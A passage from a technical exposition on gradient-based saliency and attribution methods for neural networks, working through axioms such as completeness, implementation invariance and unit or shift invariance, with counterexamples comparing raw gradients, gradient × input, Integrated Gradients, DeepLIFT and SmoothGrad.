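The saturated function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ from the previous section is a counterexample to this for all three versions. Its output is 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 2$, but its derivative at $x = 2$ is zero.

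Gradient × input can also fail when the baseline is not zero. For $F(x) = x$, with an input of 0 and a baseline of 1, the output changes by 1 but the score is 0. Likewise, if black has the value 0 and the baseline is a white page, all black ink gets a score of 0.

In a remark on how the axioms relate, Sarpong and Commey give raw saliency as an example of a method that satisfies Sensitivity(a) but not completeness. Later in the same survey they write that it satisfies neither, and their table of methods agrees. The counterexample shows that the later statement is correct. Occlusion, which replaces a feature with its baseline value and records the change in output, would have been a sound example for the remark. It satisfies Sensitivity(a) by construction, but for $x_1x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ with a baseline of zero, its two scores of 1 add up to 2, while the total change in output is 1.

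### Properties that any derivative has

The dummy axiom, or Sensitivity(b), requires that $A_i = 0$ if $F$ does not vary with $x_i$ anywhere in its domain. The derivative of a constant is zero, so all three versions pass.

Implementation invariance concerns networks that differ only on the inside. If $F$ and $G$ give the same output for every input, then $A(x, x', F) = A(x, x', G)$. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted this property because a network may have more parameters than its function needs. Training can then end at either of two sets of weights that compute the same function, and the explanation should not depend on which. The proof for gradients is short. With $e_i$ standing for a step of 1 in feature $i$,

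$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x) = \lim_{h \to 0} \frac{F(x + h e_i) - F(x)}{h}$$

and the right-hand side contains nothing but outputs. Taking absolute values or multiplying by $x_i$ adds no information about the network's interior.

Some other backward passes lack this property. Adding two copies of the hand-worked network's second hidden unit, one connected to the score with weight +1 and the other with weight −1, leaves the function unchanged because the copies cancel for every input. They also cancel in the gradient, which stays at $(3, -6, 3)$ for the input $(4, 1, 2)$. But the deconvolutional rule of Zeiler and Fergus passes back only positive signals, so it keeps the +1 and blocks the −1, and its map changes from $(5, -4, -5)$ to $(6, -3, -9)$. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation also break the axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues attribute this to the methods' use of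 finite differences instead of derivatives, because the chain rule does not hold for finite differences in general.

Symmetry requires equal treatment of features with equal roles. Let $x^*$ be $x$ with the values of features $i$ and $j$ swapped, and suppose that $F(x) = F(x^*)$ for every $x$. If $x_i = x_j$ and $x'_i = x'_j$, then $A_i = A_j$. Differentiating $F(x) = F(x^*)$ gives

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x) = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}(x^*)$$

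When $x_i = x_j$, the swap changes nothing, so $x^* = x$ and the two derivatives are equal. All three versions pass. (Sarpong and Commey's table does not credit saliency or gradient × input with symmetry, but the proof shows that it should.)

These proofs assume that the derivative exists, but it doesn't at a kink. Software usually sets the ReLU's slope at zero to 0. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn write $\max(x_1, x_2)$ as $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$, which also equals $\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + x_1$. At $(1, 1)$, backpropagation returns $(0, 1)$ for the first formula and $(1, 0)$ for the second. Two implementations of the same function therefore get different maps, and each map gives different scores to two symmetric features. Exact ties are rare among arbitrary numbers, but a uniform patch of an image, such as a black border, can produce them in a max-pooling layer.

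### Equal probabilities, unequal maps

Srinivas and Fleuret added the same function $g(x)$ to every class score, which changes the maps but not the probabilities. This does not violate implementation invariance, because the axiom applies to one output at a time and the two networks compute different class scores, $S_c(x)$ and $S_c(x) + g(x)$. Their probabilities are the same, and so are the gradients of those probabilities.

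The same holds for the usual training loss. For the correct class $i$, the loss and its gradient are

$$\ell_i = -S_i + \log \sum_j e^{S_j}, \qquad \nabla \ell_i = -\nabla S_i + \sum_j P_j \nabla S_j$$

Adding $g$ to every score adds $-\nabla g + \sum_j P_j \nabla g$ to the gradient, which is zero because the probabilities sum to one. Training on this loss therefore does not constrain $g$. A user who cares about the classification can remove $g$ by subtracting the average of all class scores from $S_c$ before differentiating.

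*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows how someone could exploit this freedom. It describes an altered version of VGG19, a standard ImageNet classifier, that outputs the same probabilities as the original. Grad-CAM heatmaps based on the altered network's class scores were badly distorted and kept highlighting the upper left corner, while those based on its probabilities did not change.

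Nobody adds such a function to an ordinary network on purpose, and ordinary gradient maps do show recognisable structure. Srinivas and Fleuret proposed that this structure appears because the class scores also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like, and the gradient of a score points towards more typical images. They tested this with 18-layer networks trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. An extra term in the training loss brought the implicit image model closer to the real distribution of images, but reduced accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%. The resulting network's gradients were better at finding pixels that could be replaced without harming accuracy, even when the classifier under test was an ordinary network with gradients of its own. This suggests that a class-score gradient partly reflects what images look like in general, rather than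 how the classifier tells them apart. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using class-score gradients for interpretation.

Implementation invariance requires equal maps only when two functions are exactly equal. Adding $\epsilon \sin(mx)$ to a function, with $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, changes no output by more than 0.001, but it can change the derivative by as much as 10, which would be enough to reorder the map of the hand-worked network. Two separately trained networks almost never compute exactly the same function, so the axiom guarantees nothing about how similar their maps will be.

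### What absolute values break

An attribution method is linear if, for any numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$,

$$A(x, x', \alpha F + \beta G) = \alpha A(x, x', F) + \beta A(x, x', G)$$

Differentiation is linear, so the signed gradient passes, and so does gradient × input. The absolute gradient fails. For $F(x) = x$ and $G(x) = -x$, the scores are 1 and 1, but $F + G$ is zero everywhere and gets a score of 0. (Sarpong and Commey's table marks saliency as linear although their definition allows absolute values. The mark is correct only for the signed version.)

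This affects the 2013 maps because each is an average of ten absolute maps from different crops. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the class score of one crop at a rate of 4 and lowers that of another at the same rate. The average of the two scores does not change with the pixel, yet the average of the two maps has a value of 4 there. The published maps are therefore not the saliency maps of the averaged score. Keeping the largest absolute value among the three colour channels has the same effect. If a pixel's derivatives are $(0.2, -0.9, 0.4)$ in one model and $(0.2, 0.9, 0.4)$ in another, both maps show 0.9, but the map of the averaged model shows 0.4.

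Averaging absolute maps can overstate the sensitivity of the averaged score but never understate it, because $|a + b| \leq |a| + |b|$. Such an average still measures how strongly the individual crops' scores respond to a pixel, which may be what the user wants to know.

### Completeness and the degree of a function

Completeness is the requirement that

$$\sum_i A_i(x, x', F) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Completeness gives the size and sign of a score a meaning, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain. A score of 3 means the method attributes to that feature an increase of 3 in the output relative to the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this clearly desirable when people use the output as a number, as in a model that estimates insurance premiums. Completeness also implies Sensitivity(a), because if only one feature differs from the baseline, its score has to account for the whole change in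 the output.

The signed gradient fails completeness even for linear functions. For $F(x) = 2x$ at $x = 3$, with a baseline of zero, the score is 2 but the output changes by 6. The signed gradient is complete for every linear function if the baseline is the input with each feature lowered by 1. In the hand-worked network, the gradient $(3, -6, 3)$ sums to 0, and the output is 13 at both $(4, 1, 2)$ and $(3, 0, 1)$. But hardly anyone would choose an image with every pixel value lowered by 1 to represent the absence of features.

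Gradient × input is complete for linear functions if the baseline is zero. For other functions, it can fail completeness because of saturation or interaction between features. For the saturated function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the score is 0 although the output has risen by 1 from the baseline. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, the scores of 1 and 1 sum to 2, while the output is 1. Removing either feature reduces the output to 0, so each is credited with the whole output and the sum counts it twice, even though nothing is saturated.

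An identity due to Euler covers both failures. A function is homogeneous of degree $k$ if stretching the input by a factor $\alpha$ multiplies the output by $\alpha^k$:

$$F(\alpha x) = \alpha^k F(x)$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $\alpha$ and setting $\alpha = 1$ gives

$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x) = k\,F(x)$$

The left-hand side is the sum of the gradient × input scores, so the scores add up to $k$ times the output. The derivation uses only values of $\alpha$ close to 1, so the function only needs to be homogeneous near the input. Every function in the table is zero at the all-zero baseline.

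| Function | Input | Degree near the input | Sum of gradient × input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $3\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3)$ | (4, 1, 2) | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| $x_1x_2$ | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 1 |

A saturated output has degree 0, because scaling the input slightly doesn't change the output. A product of several features has a degree above 1. Completeness holds at degree 1. The bias-free ReLU networks that Montavon and colleagues considered have this degree, because weighted sums, ReLUs and max pooling all double their outputs when their inputs double.

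*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) turned this into a design principle by removing the bias terms from ordinary networks, with a surprisingly small reported effect on accuracy in two areas of application. For such networks, with a zero baseline, gradient × input equals Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along the line from the baseline to the input. One backward pass is then enough to compute an attribution that satisfies all the 2017 axioms. Sarpong and Commey's statement that gradient × input is complete only for linear functions is therefore too narrow. For a homogeneous function of degree $k$, Integrated Gradients equals gradient × input divided by $k$. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, this gives 1/2 to each feature, the same as the Shapley value.

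With biases, a ReLU network has the form $w^T x + b$ within each linear region, where $b$ collects the biases that reach the output through active units. The gradient × input scores add up to $F(x) - b$, so they are complete relative to a zero baseline only if $b$ equals $F(0)$. In the earlier example, $\text{ReLU}(x - 10)$, $b$ is −10, which is why the score exceeded the output by 10.

Even where completeness holds, it constrains only the sum of the scores. The bias-free function $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ has an output of zero at $(1, 2)$, and both scores are zero, so the sum is correct. But removing $x_2$ would raise the output to 1, which its score of zero does not reflect. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$, gradient × input gives $(1, 0)$, crediting only the smaller feature, while the Shapley value gives $(1/2, 1/2)$. Both sum to the output of 1, so both satisfy completeness. Sundararajan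 and colleagues, whose own method also gives $(1, 0)$, call the preference for one of these answers somewhat subjective.

### Centimetres and shifted pixels

Changing a feature's unit should not change its importance. Suppose $z_i = c\,x_i$ is the same feature in a new unit, and $G$ is the same model rewritten for that unit, so that $G(z) = F(x)$. Invariance to units requires the scores for $F$ and $G$ to be equal. By the chain rule,

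$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{c}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

so the signed and absolute gradients fail. In gradient × input, the factor $c$ in the feature's value cancels the $1/c$ in the derivative, and the score stays the same.

Take a made-up linear model that scores a person as 50 times their height in metres plus 0.9 times their weight in kilograms.

| | Height | Weight |
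|---|---|---|
| Value | 1.80 m, or 180 cm | 75 kg |
| Gradient, height in metres | 50 | 0.9 |
| Gradient, height in centimetres | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Gradient × input, either unit | 90 | 67.5 |

For the same model and person, height appears to be about 55 times as important as weight when measured in metres, but only about half as important when measured in centimetres. One derivative is in points per unit of length and the other in points per kilogram, so ranking them has no meaning until someone decides how many centimetres to compare with a kilogram. A common remedy is to measure each feature in standard deviations, but the ranking then depends on how much the features vary in the chosen dataset.

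The problem is hard to see in images because all pixels share a unit. Switching from a scale of 0 to 255 to a scale of 0 to 1 multiplies every derivative by 255, and rescaling the map for display removes this factor. A milder version of the problem can occur if preprocessing divides each colour channel by its own standard deviation, since this may change which channel has the largest derivative.

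Shifting the data has the opposite effect on the two methods. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, proposed an axiom they called input invariance and tested it by adding a constant vector $m$ to every input. To compensate, they changed the bias of each unit in the first layer from $b$ to $b - w^T m$. The shift then cancels:

$$w^T(x + m) + b - w^T m = w^T x + b$$

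Every later layer receives the same numbers as before, so the predictions are the same.

They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on handwritten digits from MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1. They then built a second network for the same digits, with values between −1 and 0. Both were 98.3% accurate. The raw gradient gave identical heatmaps for the two networks, while gradient × input gave different ones. In the first encoding, the black background is 0 and gets no score. In the second, the white strokes are 0, so the digit gets no score and the background can get one. Shifting the inputs of the hand-worked network by −1 has a similar effect. The gradient remains $(3, -6, 3)$, but gradient × input changes from $(12, -6, 6)$ to $(9, 0, 3)$.

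Kindermans and colleagues also showed that one can choose the shift to produce a particular picture. If pixel $i$ has derivative $g_i$ and should get score $s_i$, the shift must satisfy $(x_i + m_i)\,g_i = s_i$, so $m_i = s_i/g_i - x_i$ wherever $g_i$ is not zero. They chose a constant shift of this kind to make the gradient × input scores of a digit match a hand-drawn cat.

They say the raw gradient succeeds because the two networks have identical weights, and that it would fail if the weights differed, even if the predictions were identical for every input. This is too pessimistic for the gradient of a given output. If $F_2(x + m) = F_1(x)$ for all $x$, differentiating both sides shows that the gradients agree whatever the weights are.

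The seriousness of gradient × input's failure depends on what zero means. Zero is black in the first encoding and white in the second, so the two sets of scores measure contributions relative to different baselines and need not agree. Multiplying the gradient by $x - x'$ passes both tests if the baseline $x'$ shifts and rescales with the data. When the baseline is left implicit, a routine preprocessing step can change it without anyone noticing.

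### Continuity

A method is continuous if small enough changes to the input change its scores by arbitrarily little. In a ReLU network, the output is continuous, but the gradient can jump wherever a unit switches on or off, as in $\text{ReLU}(x - 10)$ at $x = 10$. Taking the absolute value or multiplying by the input does not remove that jump, so all three versions of the method fail this axiom.

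Raw gradients satisfy the continuity axiom for smooth networks, but this may matter little in practice. The softplus function, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta z})$, is a smooth version of the ReLU. With $\beta = 1000$, its slope rises from 0.007 at $z = -0.005$ to 0.993 at $z = 0.005$. The gradient is continuous, but a tiny change to the image would still raise a pixel's score sharply from almost zero. Sarpong and Commey also list a stronger axiom, Lipschitz stability, which limits the change in the scores to a fixed multiple of the change in the input. For this softplus, that multiple would have to be at least 250.

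### Results

Counting the axioms a method satisfies is a poor way to rank it, because a method that gives every feature a score of zero satisfies seven of these nine, two more than the signed gradient. Only Sensitivity(a) and completeness require a nonzero score, and the raw gradient fails both. Hesse and colleagues reach the same conclusions on the six axioms from 2017. Their table puts the gradient and gradient × input in one column, which is correct for those six but not for the axioms about units and shifts. The results below apply wherever the function is differentiable.

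| Axiom | Signed gradient | Absolute gradient | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity(a) | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Dummy, or Sensitivity(b) | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Implementation invariance | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Linearity | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Completeness | Fails | Fails | Fails in general; holds for bias-free ReLU networks with a zero baseline |
| Symmetry | Holds | Holds | Holds |
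| Invariance to units | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Invariance to a constant shift | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Continuity | Fails for ReLU networks | Fails for ReLU networks | Fails for ReLU networks |

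## Theorems on repaired methods and on what no saliency map can satisfy

The raw gradient fails Sensitivity(a) and completeness because it contains only the slope at the input. In Integrated Gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues replaced that slope with its average along the path from the baseline to the input. Other researchers tried different repairs, and some proved limits on whole classes of methods.

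### From the slope at a point to the slope along a line

Let $g(t) = F(x' + t(x - x'))$ be the output after a fraction $t$ of the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. By the chain rule, its slope is

$$g'(t) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)$$

The fundamental theorem of calculus equates the integral of $g'$ from 0 to 1 with $g(1) - g(0)$, which is $F(x) - F(x')$. Integrating the sum term by term gives

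$$F(x) - F(x') = \sum_i \underbrace{(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\,dt}_{\text{Integrated Gradients score of feature } i}$$

Each feature's score is the change in that feature multiplied by the output's average slope with respect to it along the line. The equation also proves completeness, because the integral splits the change in the output into these scores.

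The saturated function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ has a slope of 1 from the baseline at 0 to $x = 1$, and a slope of 0 from there to the input at 2. The average slope is 1/2 and the change in $x$ is 2, so the score is 1, the full change in the output, whereas the raw gradient at the input is 0.

Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the change in the output and using more points if they don't. With 20 points spaced 0.1 apart and ending at the input, the score for the saturated function is 0.9, and with 300 points it is 0.993.

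The proof requires the derivatives to exist at almost every point of the line. In a ReLU network the line normally crosses kinks at isolated points, which don't affect an integral, but it can also run along a kink. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ between $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, whose partial derivatives don't exist anywhere on the line. As with the raw gradient at a tie, software returns $(0, 1)$ or $(1, 0)$, depending on the formula for the maximum. Replacing the ReLU with the softplus in either formula gives $(1/2, 1/2)$.

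Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, but it keeps some of the gradient's faults, including discontinuity. With a zero baseline, its scores for $\max(x_1, x_2)$ are $(3, 0)$ at $(3, 2.99)$ and $(0, 3)$ at $(2.99, 3)$. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, prove that the scores change at a limited rate if the model's gradient does, but a ReLU network's gradient jumps, so the result does not cover it.

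### What the baseline decides

For $x_1x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ with the baseline $(0, 0)$, both inputs equal $t$ along the line from the baseline. Both partial derivatives average 1/2 on this line, so each feature gets a score of 1/2. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, only $x_2$ changes. The derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1 = 1$ along the whole line, so the scores are $(0, 1)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 in both cases, and both sets of scores sum to 1, so both are complete.

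More generally, a baseline of $(a, 0)$ gives

$$\left(\frac{1-a}{2},\ \frac{1+a}{2}\right)$$

so a suitable choice of $a$ produces any split that adds up to 1, including $(3/2, -1/2)$ for $a = -2$. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with an output near zero, but every baseline of the form $(a, 0)$ has an output of exactly zero. They therefore add that a baseline should contain no signal at all. Otherwise one could take a photograph of a microscope, alter it slightly until its elephant score was zero, and use it as the baseline for a photograph of an elephant. The scores could then reflect features of the altered microscope.

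Changing the baseline can also reverse the sign of a score. For the hand-worked network with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the same scores as gradient × input, $(12, -6, 6)$. With the baseline $(4, 1, 0)$, which differs from the input only in $x_3$, the score for $x_3$ changes from 6 to −4 because setting $x_3$ to zero raises the output from 13 to 17. The other features get zero.

For images, a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, as in gradient × input. Lundstrom and colleagues note that this is a problem for a network that recognises blackbirds by their colour. One remedy averages the scores from a black and a white baseline, and another averages over baselines taken from the training images. The scores then add up to the network's output for the image minus its average output for the baselines, which is a modified form of completeness. Because each score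 now compares the image with a mixture of other images, it is harder to say what a feature's absence means.

### Finite differences in DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, a method by Shrikumar and colleagues, compares the input with a baseline one unit at a time. For each unit, it divides the change in output by the change in input. It then multiplies these ratios backwards through the network, instead of the slopes that backpropagation uses.

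In $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, moving $x$ from 0 to 2 takes the ReLU's input from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio of output change to input change is $(-1)/(-2) = 1/2$. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, so the ratio for the whole network is also 1/2. The flat part of the function halves the ratio but doesn't reduce it to zero. DeepLIFT's score is therefore $2 \times 1/2 = 1$, the same as the Integrated Gradients score.

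The two methods can disagree when several inputs meet in a deeper network. Sundararajan and colleagues compare

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

These networks have the same output for every input. If $x_1$ is at least 1, the expressions inside the outer ReLUs are equal, and otherwise both outputs are zero. The scores below are for the input $(3, 1)$ and a zero baseline.

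| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, $f$ or $g$ | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, $f$ | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, $g$ | 2 | −1 |

Consider $x_1$ in network $g$ as the input moves along the line $(3t, t)$ from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$. The inner unit $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ switches on at $t = 1/3$ and the outer unit at $t = 1/2$, so $x_1$ affects the output only in the second half, and its average slope is 1/2. DeepLIFT uses only the two ends of the line. The inner unit's ratio is 2/3. The outer unit's ratio is 1 because its input and output both go from 0 to 1, and DeepLIFT misses that the input was negative in between. The product is 2/3, which is larger than the correct 1/2 because DeepLIFT multiplies the units' average slopes instead of averaging the product of their slopes along the line.

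DeepLIFT is fast because it needs only one backward pass, but its scores partly describe how the network is built rather than what it computes. Sundararajan and colleagues explain this failure with an inequality for a single chain of functions. In that case, however, the ratios cancel and the chain rule holds. The failure arises when two or more inputs share a unit.

### SmoothGrad: the gradient of a blurred function

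SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting gradients. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe it with Gaussian noise $\xi$ of standard deviation $\sigma$. For a ReLU network, one can average first and differentiate afterwards:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla F(x + \xi)\big] = \nabla F_\sigma(x), \qquad F_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[F(x + \xi)\big]$$

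$F_\sigma$ is a blurred copy of the model $F$, and its value at each point is the average of $F$ over the surrounding points. SmoothGrad is therefore the raw gradient of $F_\sigma$, and it approaches the raw gradient of $F$ as $\sigma$ shrinks to zero.

Blurring the gradient makes it continuous. For $\text{ReLU}(x - 10)$, the raw gradient jumps from 0 to 1 at $x = 10$, but SmoothGrad's expected value with $\sigma = 0.5$ rises only from 0.492 at $x = 9.99$ to 0.508 at $x = 10.01$.

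SmoothGrad does much less for saturation. For $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the slope at a noisy copy is 1 only if the noise lowers $x$ by more than 1. SmoothGrad's score is the probability of this, about 0.02 for $\sigma = 0.5$ and 0.16 for $\sigma = 1$. The score is no longer zero, but it depends on the amount of noise and not on any baseline, so in general it cannot equal the change from a baseline. The noise doesn't help with interactions either. For $x_1x_2$, noise that is independent between the features averages out, so $F_\sigma = F$ and SmoothGrad returns the raw gradient $(1, 1)$ at $(1, 1)$, which sums to 2 instead of 1. SmoothGrad can also fail Sensitivity(a). For $F(x) = x^2$ at $x = 0$, with a baseline of 1, the positive and negative slopes on either side cancel and the score is zero.

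### Which methods the axioms leave

A straight line is only one way to get from the baseline to the input. A path method follows some chosen route $\gamma(t)$ and credits each feature with the change in output that accumulates while that feature moves:

$$A_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{dt}\,dt$$

For the function $x_1x_2$, raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 and then $x_2$ from 0 to 1 gives the attributions $(0, 1)$, and the opposite order gives $(1, 0)$. The Shapley value is their average, $(1/2, 1/2)$.

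Sundararajan and colleagues argued for Integrated Gradients by claiming that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, the dummy axiom, linearity and completeness, and that the straight line is the only path that also preserves symmetry. They acknowledged that averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value, also satisfy the axioms, but considered the Shapley value impractical for images because 10,000 pixels have $10{,}000!$ possible orders.

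They based the claim about path methods on a theorem that Eric Friedman proved in 2004 for cost sharing. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions. Friedman assumes that cost functions are smooth, start at zero and never fall when someone's demand rises, and that nobody's share is negative. Under those conditions, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom are exactly the averages of monotone path methods, in which each feature moves in one direction only. But a class score can fall as a pixel gets brighter, so attributions must be allowed to be negative.

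If scores can be negative, stranger methods also satisfy the axioms. For $x_1x_2$ with the baseline $(0, 0)$ and the input $(1, 1)$, a path can go once around the square, through $(0, 1)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$ and back to $(0, 0)$, before following the diagonal to the input. The top edge gives $x_1$ a credit of 1, the right-hand edge gives $x_2$ a credit of −1, and the other two edges contribute nothing. The diagonal then adds 1/2 to each, for a total of $(3/2, -1/2)$. A second lap would make it $(5/2, -3/2)$. Each pair of scores sums to 1, and the method satisfies all four axioms. But $x_1x_2$ never decreases as either input rises within the square, so no average of monotone paths can give $x_2$ a negative score. Lundstrom and colleagues use a counterexample of this kind to show that the 2017 claim is false.

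They restore it with another axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative scores whenever the output never falls as features move from their baseline towards their input values. For smooth functions, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and this new axiom if and only if it is an average of monotone path methods. The proof adds a steep linear function to the model so that the sum never decreases, applies Friedman's theorem to the sum, and then uses linearity to subtract the linear function's scores. The result extends to ReLU networks if almost all the paths avoid running along kinks. The 2022 paper left open the conjecture that every method satisfying the original four axioms is an average of path methods, including paths with loops.

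Completeness alone does not imply Sensitivity(a), contrary to the usual argument, because a complete method could attribute the change in output to a feature that stays at its baseline value. The implication holds for monotone path methods, including Integrated Gradients, because they assign zero to any such feature.

Lerma and Lucas found the gap in the symmetry claim in 2021. The symmetry axiom applies only when two interchangeable features have equal input values and equal baseline values, so a method can satisfy it by following the straight line in those cases and taking any other path elsewhere.

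Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later gave several sets of conditions that do single out Integrated Gradients. In the table, invariance to units and shifts assumes the baseline changes along with the data.

| Methods considered | Conditions that leave only Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|
| Single monotone paths | Symmetry; invariance to units and shifts |
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness; linearity; non-decreasing positivity; invariance to units and shifts; proportionality |
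| All methods with a baseline | Completeness; linearity; dummy; non-decreasing positivity; symmetric monotonicity |
| All methods with a baseline, for analytic functions | A fixed rule for splitting products; continuity under Taylor approximation |

Symmetric monotonicity requires that if one feature's slope never exceeds another's between the baseline and the input, its score per unit of change is no larger either. Proportionality requires that when the output depends only on the sum of the features, their scores are proportional to their values. For $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$ at $(3, 1)$ with a zero baseline, the proportional scores are $(3/4, 1/4)$, while the Shapley value is $(1/2, 1/2)$ because either feature alone brings the output to 1. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality seems more natural for sharing costs than for explaining networks.

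The rule for products divides the credit according to the exponents. For $x_1^{100}x_2$ at $(2, 2)$, Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ 100/101 of the credit, whereas the Shapley value gives each feature half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the unequal split more equitable. Someone who asks what happens when a feature is removed may well prefer the equal split, since removing either feature reduces the output to zero. Each uniqueness theorem is valid but relies on a condition that already favours the way Integrated Gradients divides credit. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists.

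### Completeness against weak dependence

Integrated Gradients gains completeness but loses a property of the raw gradient that Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, call weak dependence. A map has this property if, within one linear region of a ReLU network, it depends only on the region's weights and bias and not on where in the region the input lies. The raw gradient has it because the score in such a region is $w^Tx + b$, whose gradient is $w$ at every point. Srinivas and Fleuret consider weak dependence a minimal requirement for a map that describes local behaviour.

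Weak dependence conflicts with completeness in its usual sense, which requires the scores to sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. If the baseline $x'$ stays fixed while the input $x$ moves within a region where $w$ is not zero, weak dependence keeps the scores and their sum constant. But the output changes, so the sum cannot equal $F(x) - F(x')$ everywhere in the region.

Srinivas and Fleuret prove a broader version. They call a map complete if the output can be computed from the map and the input by some fixed rule, not necessarily by adding the scores. A linear function of $D$ features has $D + 1$ parameters ($D$ weights and one bias), but a saliency map has only $D$ numbers, so they conclude that two different linear functions must share a map. If that map were complete, the two functions would have to agree at every point of the region, which is impossible for different linear functions.

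Counting alone doesn't justify the step from $D + 1$ numbers to $D$, because one real number can encode two. For the function $3.5x + 7.2$, interleaving the digits of the weight and the bias gives 37.52, and anyone who knows the rule can recover both. (Infinitely long decimals and minus signs need extra rules.) A map that used this number as its score would be constant within the region and allow exact recovery of the output, so it would satisfy both definitions. But it would be a useless measure of importance, because a tiny change in the weight or bias can change a leading digit.

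The proof also needs to assume continuity, meaning that small changes in the weights and bias produce small changes in the map. Invariance of domain, a theorem from topology, then shows that a continuous function from $D + 1$ dimensions to $D$ must send two different points to the same place, which completes the proof. The raw gradient satisfies this assumption because its map is $w$ itself. The conflict also disappears for networks without biases, as Srinivas and Fleuret note, because the gradient then determines the output as $w^Tx$, even though the scores don't add up to it.

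A piecewise linear function shows what goes wrong when a method satisfies completeness. The function equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients at a point $(s, s)$ with $s > 1$ gives $x_1$ a score of $1 + 3(s - 1)$ and $x_2$ a score of $3 + (s - 1)$. The same linear rule holds at all these points, but $x_2$ scores higher when $s < 2$ and $x_1$ scores higher when $s > 2$.

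| Input | Raw gradient | Integrated Gradients | Larger score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) | $x_2$ |
| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (4, 4) | Equal |
| (4, 4) | (3, 1) | (10, 6) | $x_1$ |

No ReLU network computes this function, because its value drops from about 4 to 0 when one input crosses 1 without the other. The same effect also occurs with the continuous function $x_1 + 3x_2 + 4\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$. Its gradient is $(5, 3)$ at all three points, while Integrated Gradients gives $(3.5, 4.5)$, $(6, 6)$ and $(16, 12)$.

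Srinivas and Fleuret call the scores at $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(2, 2)$ counter-intuitive because the output is more sensitive to $x_1$ at both points. But the scores correctly describe how the output grew from zero, so the example counts against Integrated Gradients only as a measure of local sensitivity. On the way to $(1, 1)$, $x_2$ added 3 and $x_1$ added only 1, and at $(1.5, 1.5)$ the steeper slope in $x_1$ has not yet made up the difference.

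### Scoring the biases too

Since a saliency map has too few numbers, Srinivas and Fleuret add more. Multiplying the input and every bias of a ReLU network by the same positive factor multiplies the output by that factor. Euler's identity, which made gradient × input complete for networks without biases, therefore applies to the inputs and biases together:

$$F(x) = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial b_j}$$

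The full gradient consists of the input gradient and the bias terms. It accounts exactly for the output without a baseline, and it stays constant within each linear region. In the hand-worked network, the inputs contribute $12 - 6 + 6$ and the one bias contributes 1, which add up to the output of 13.

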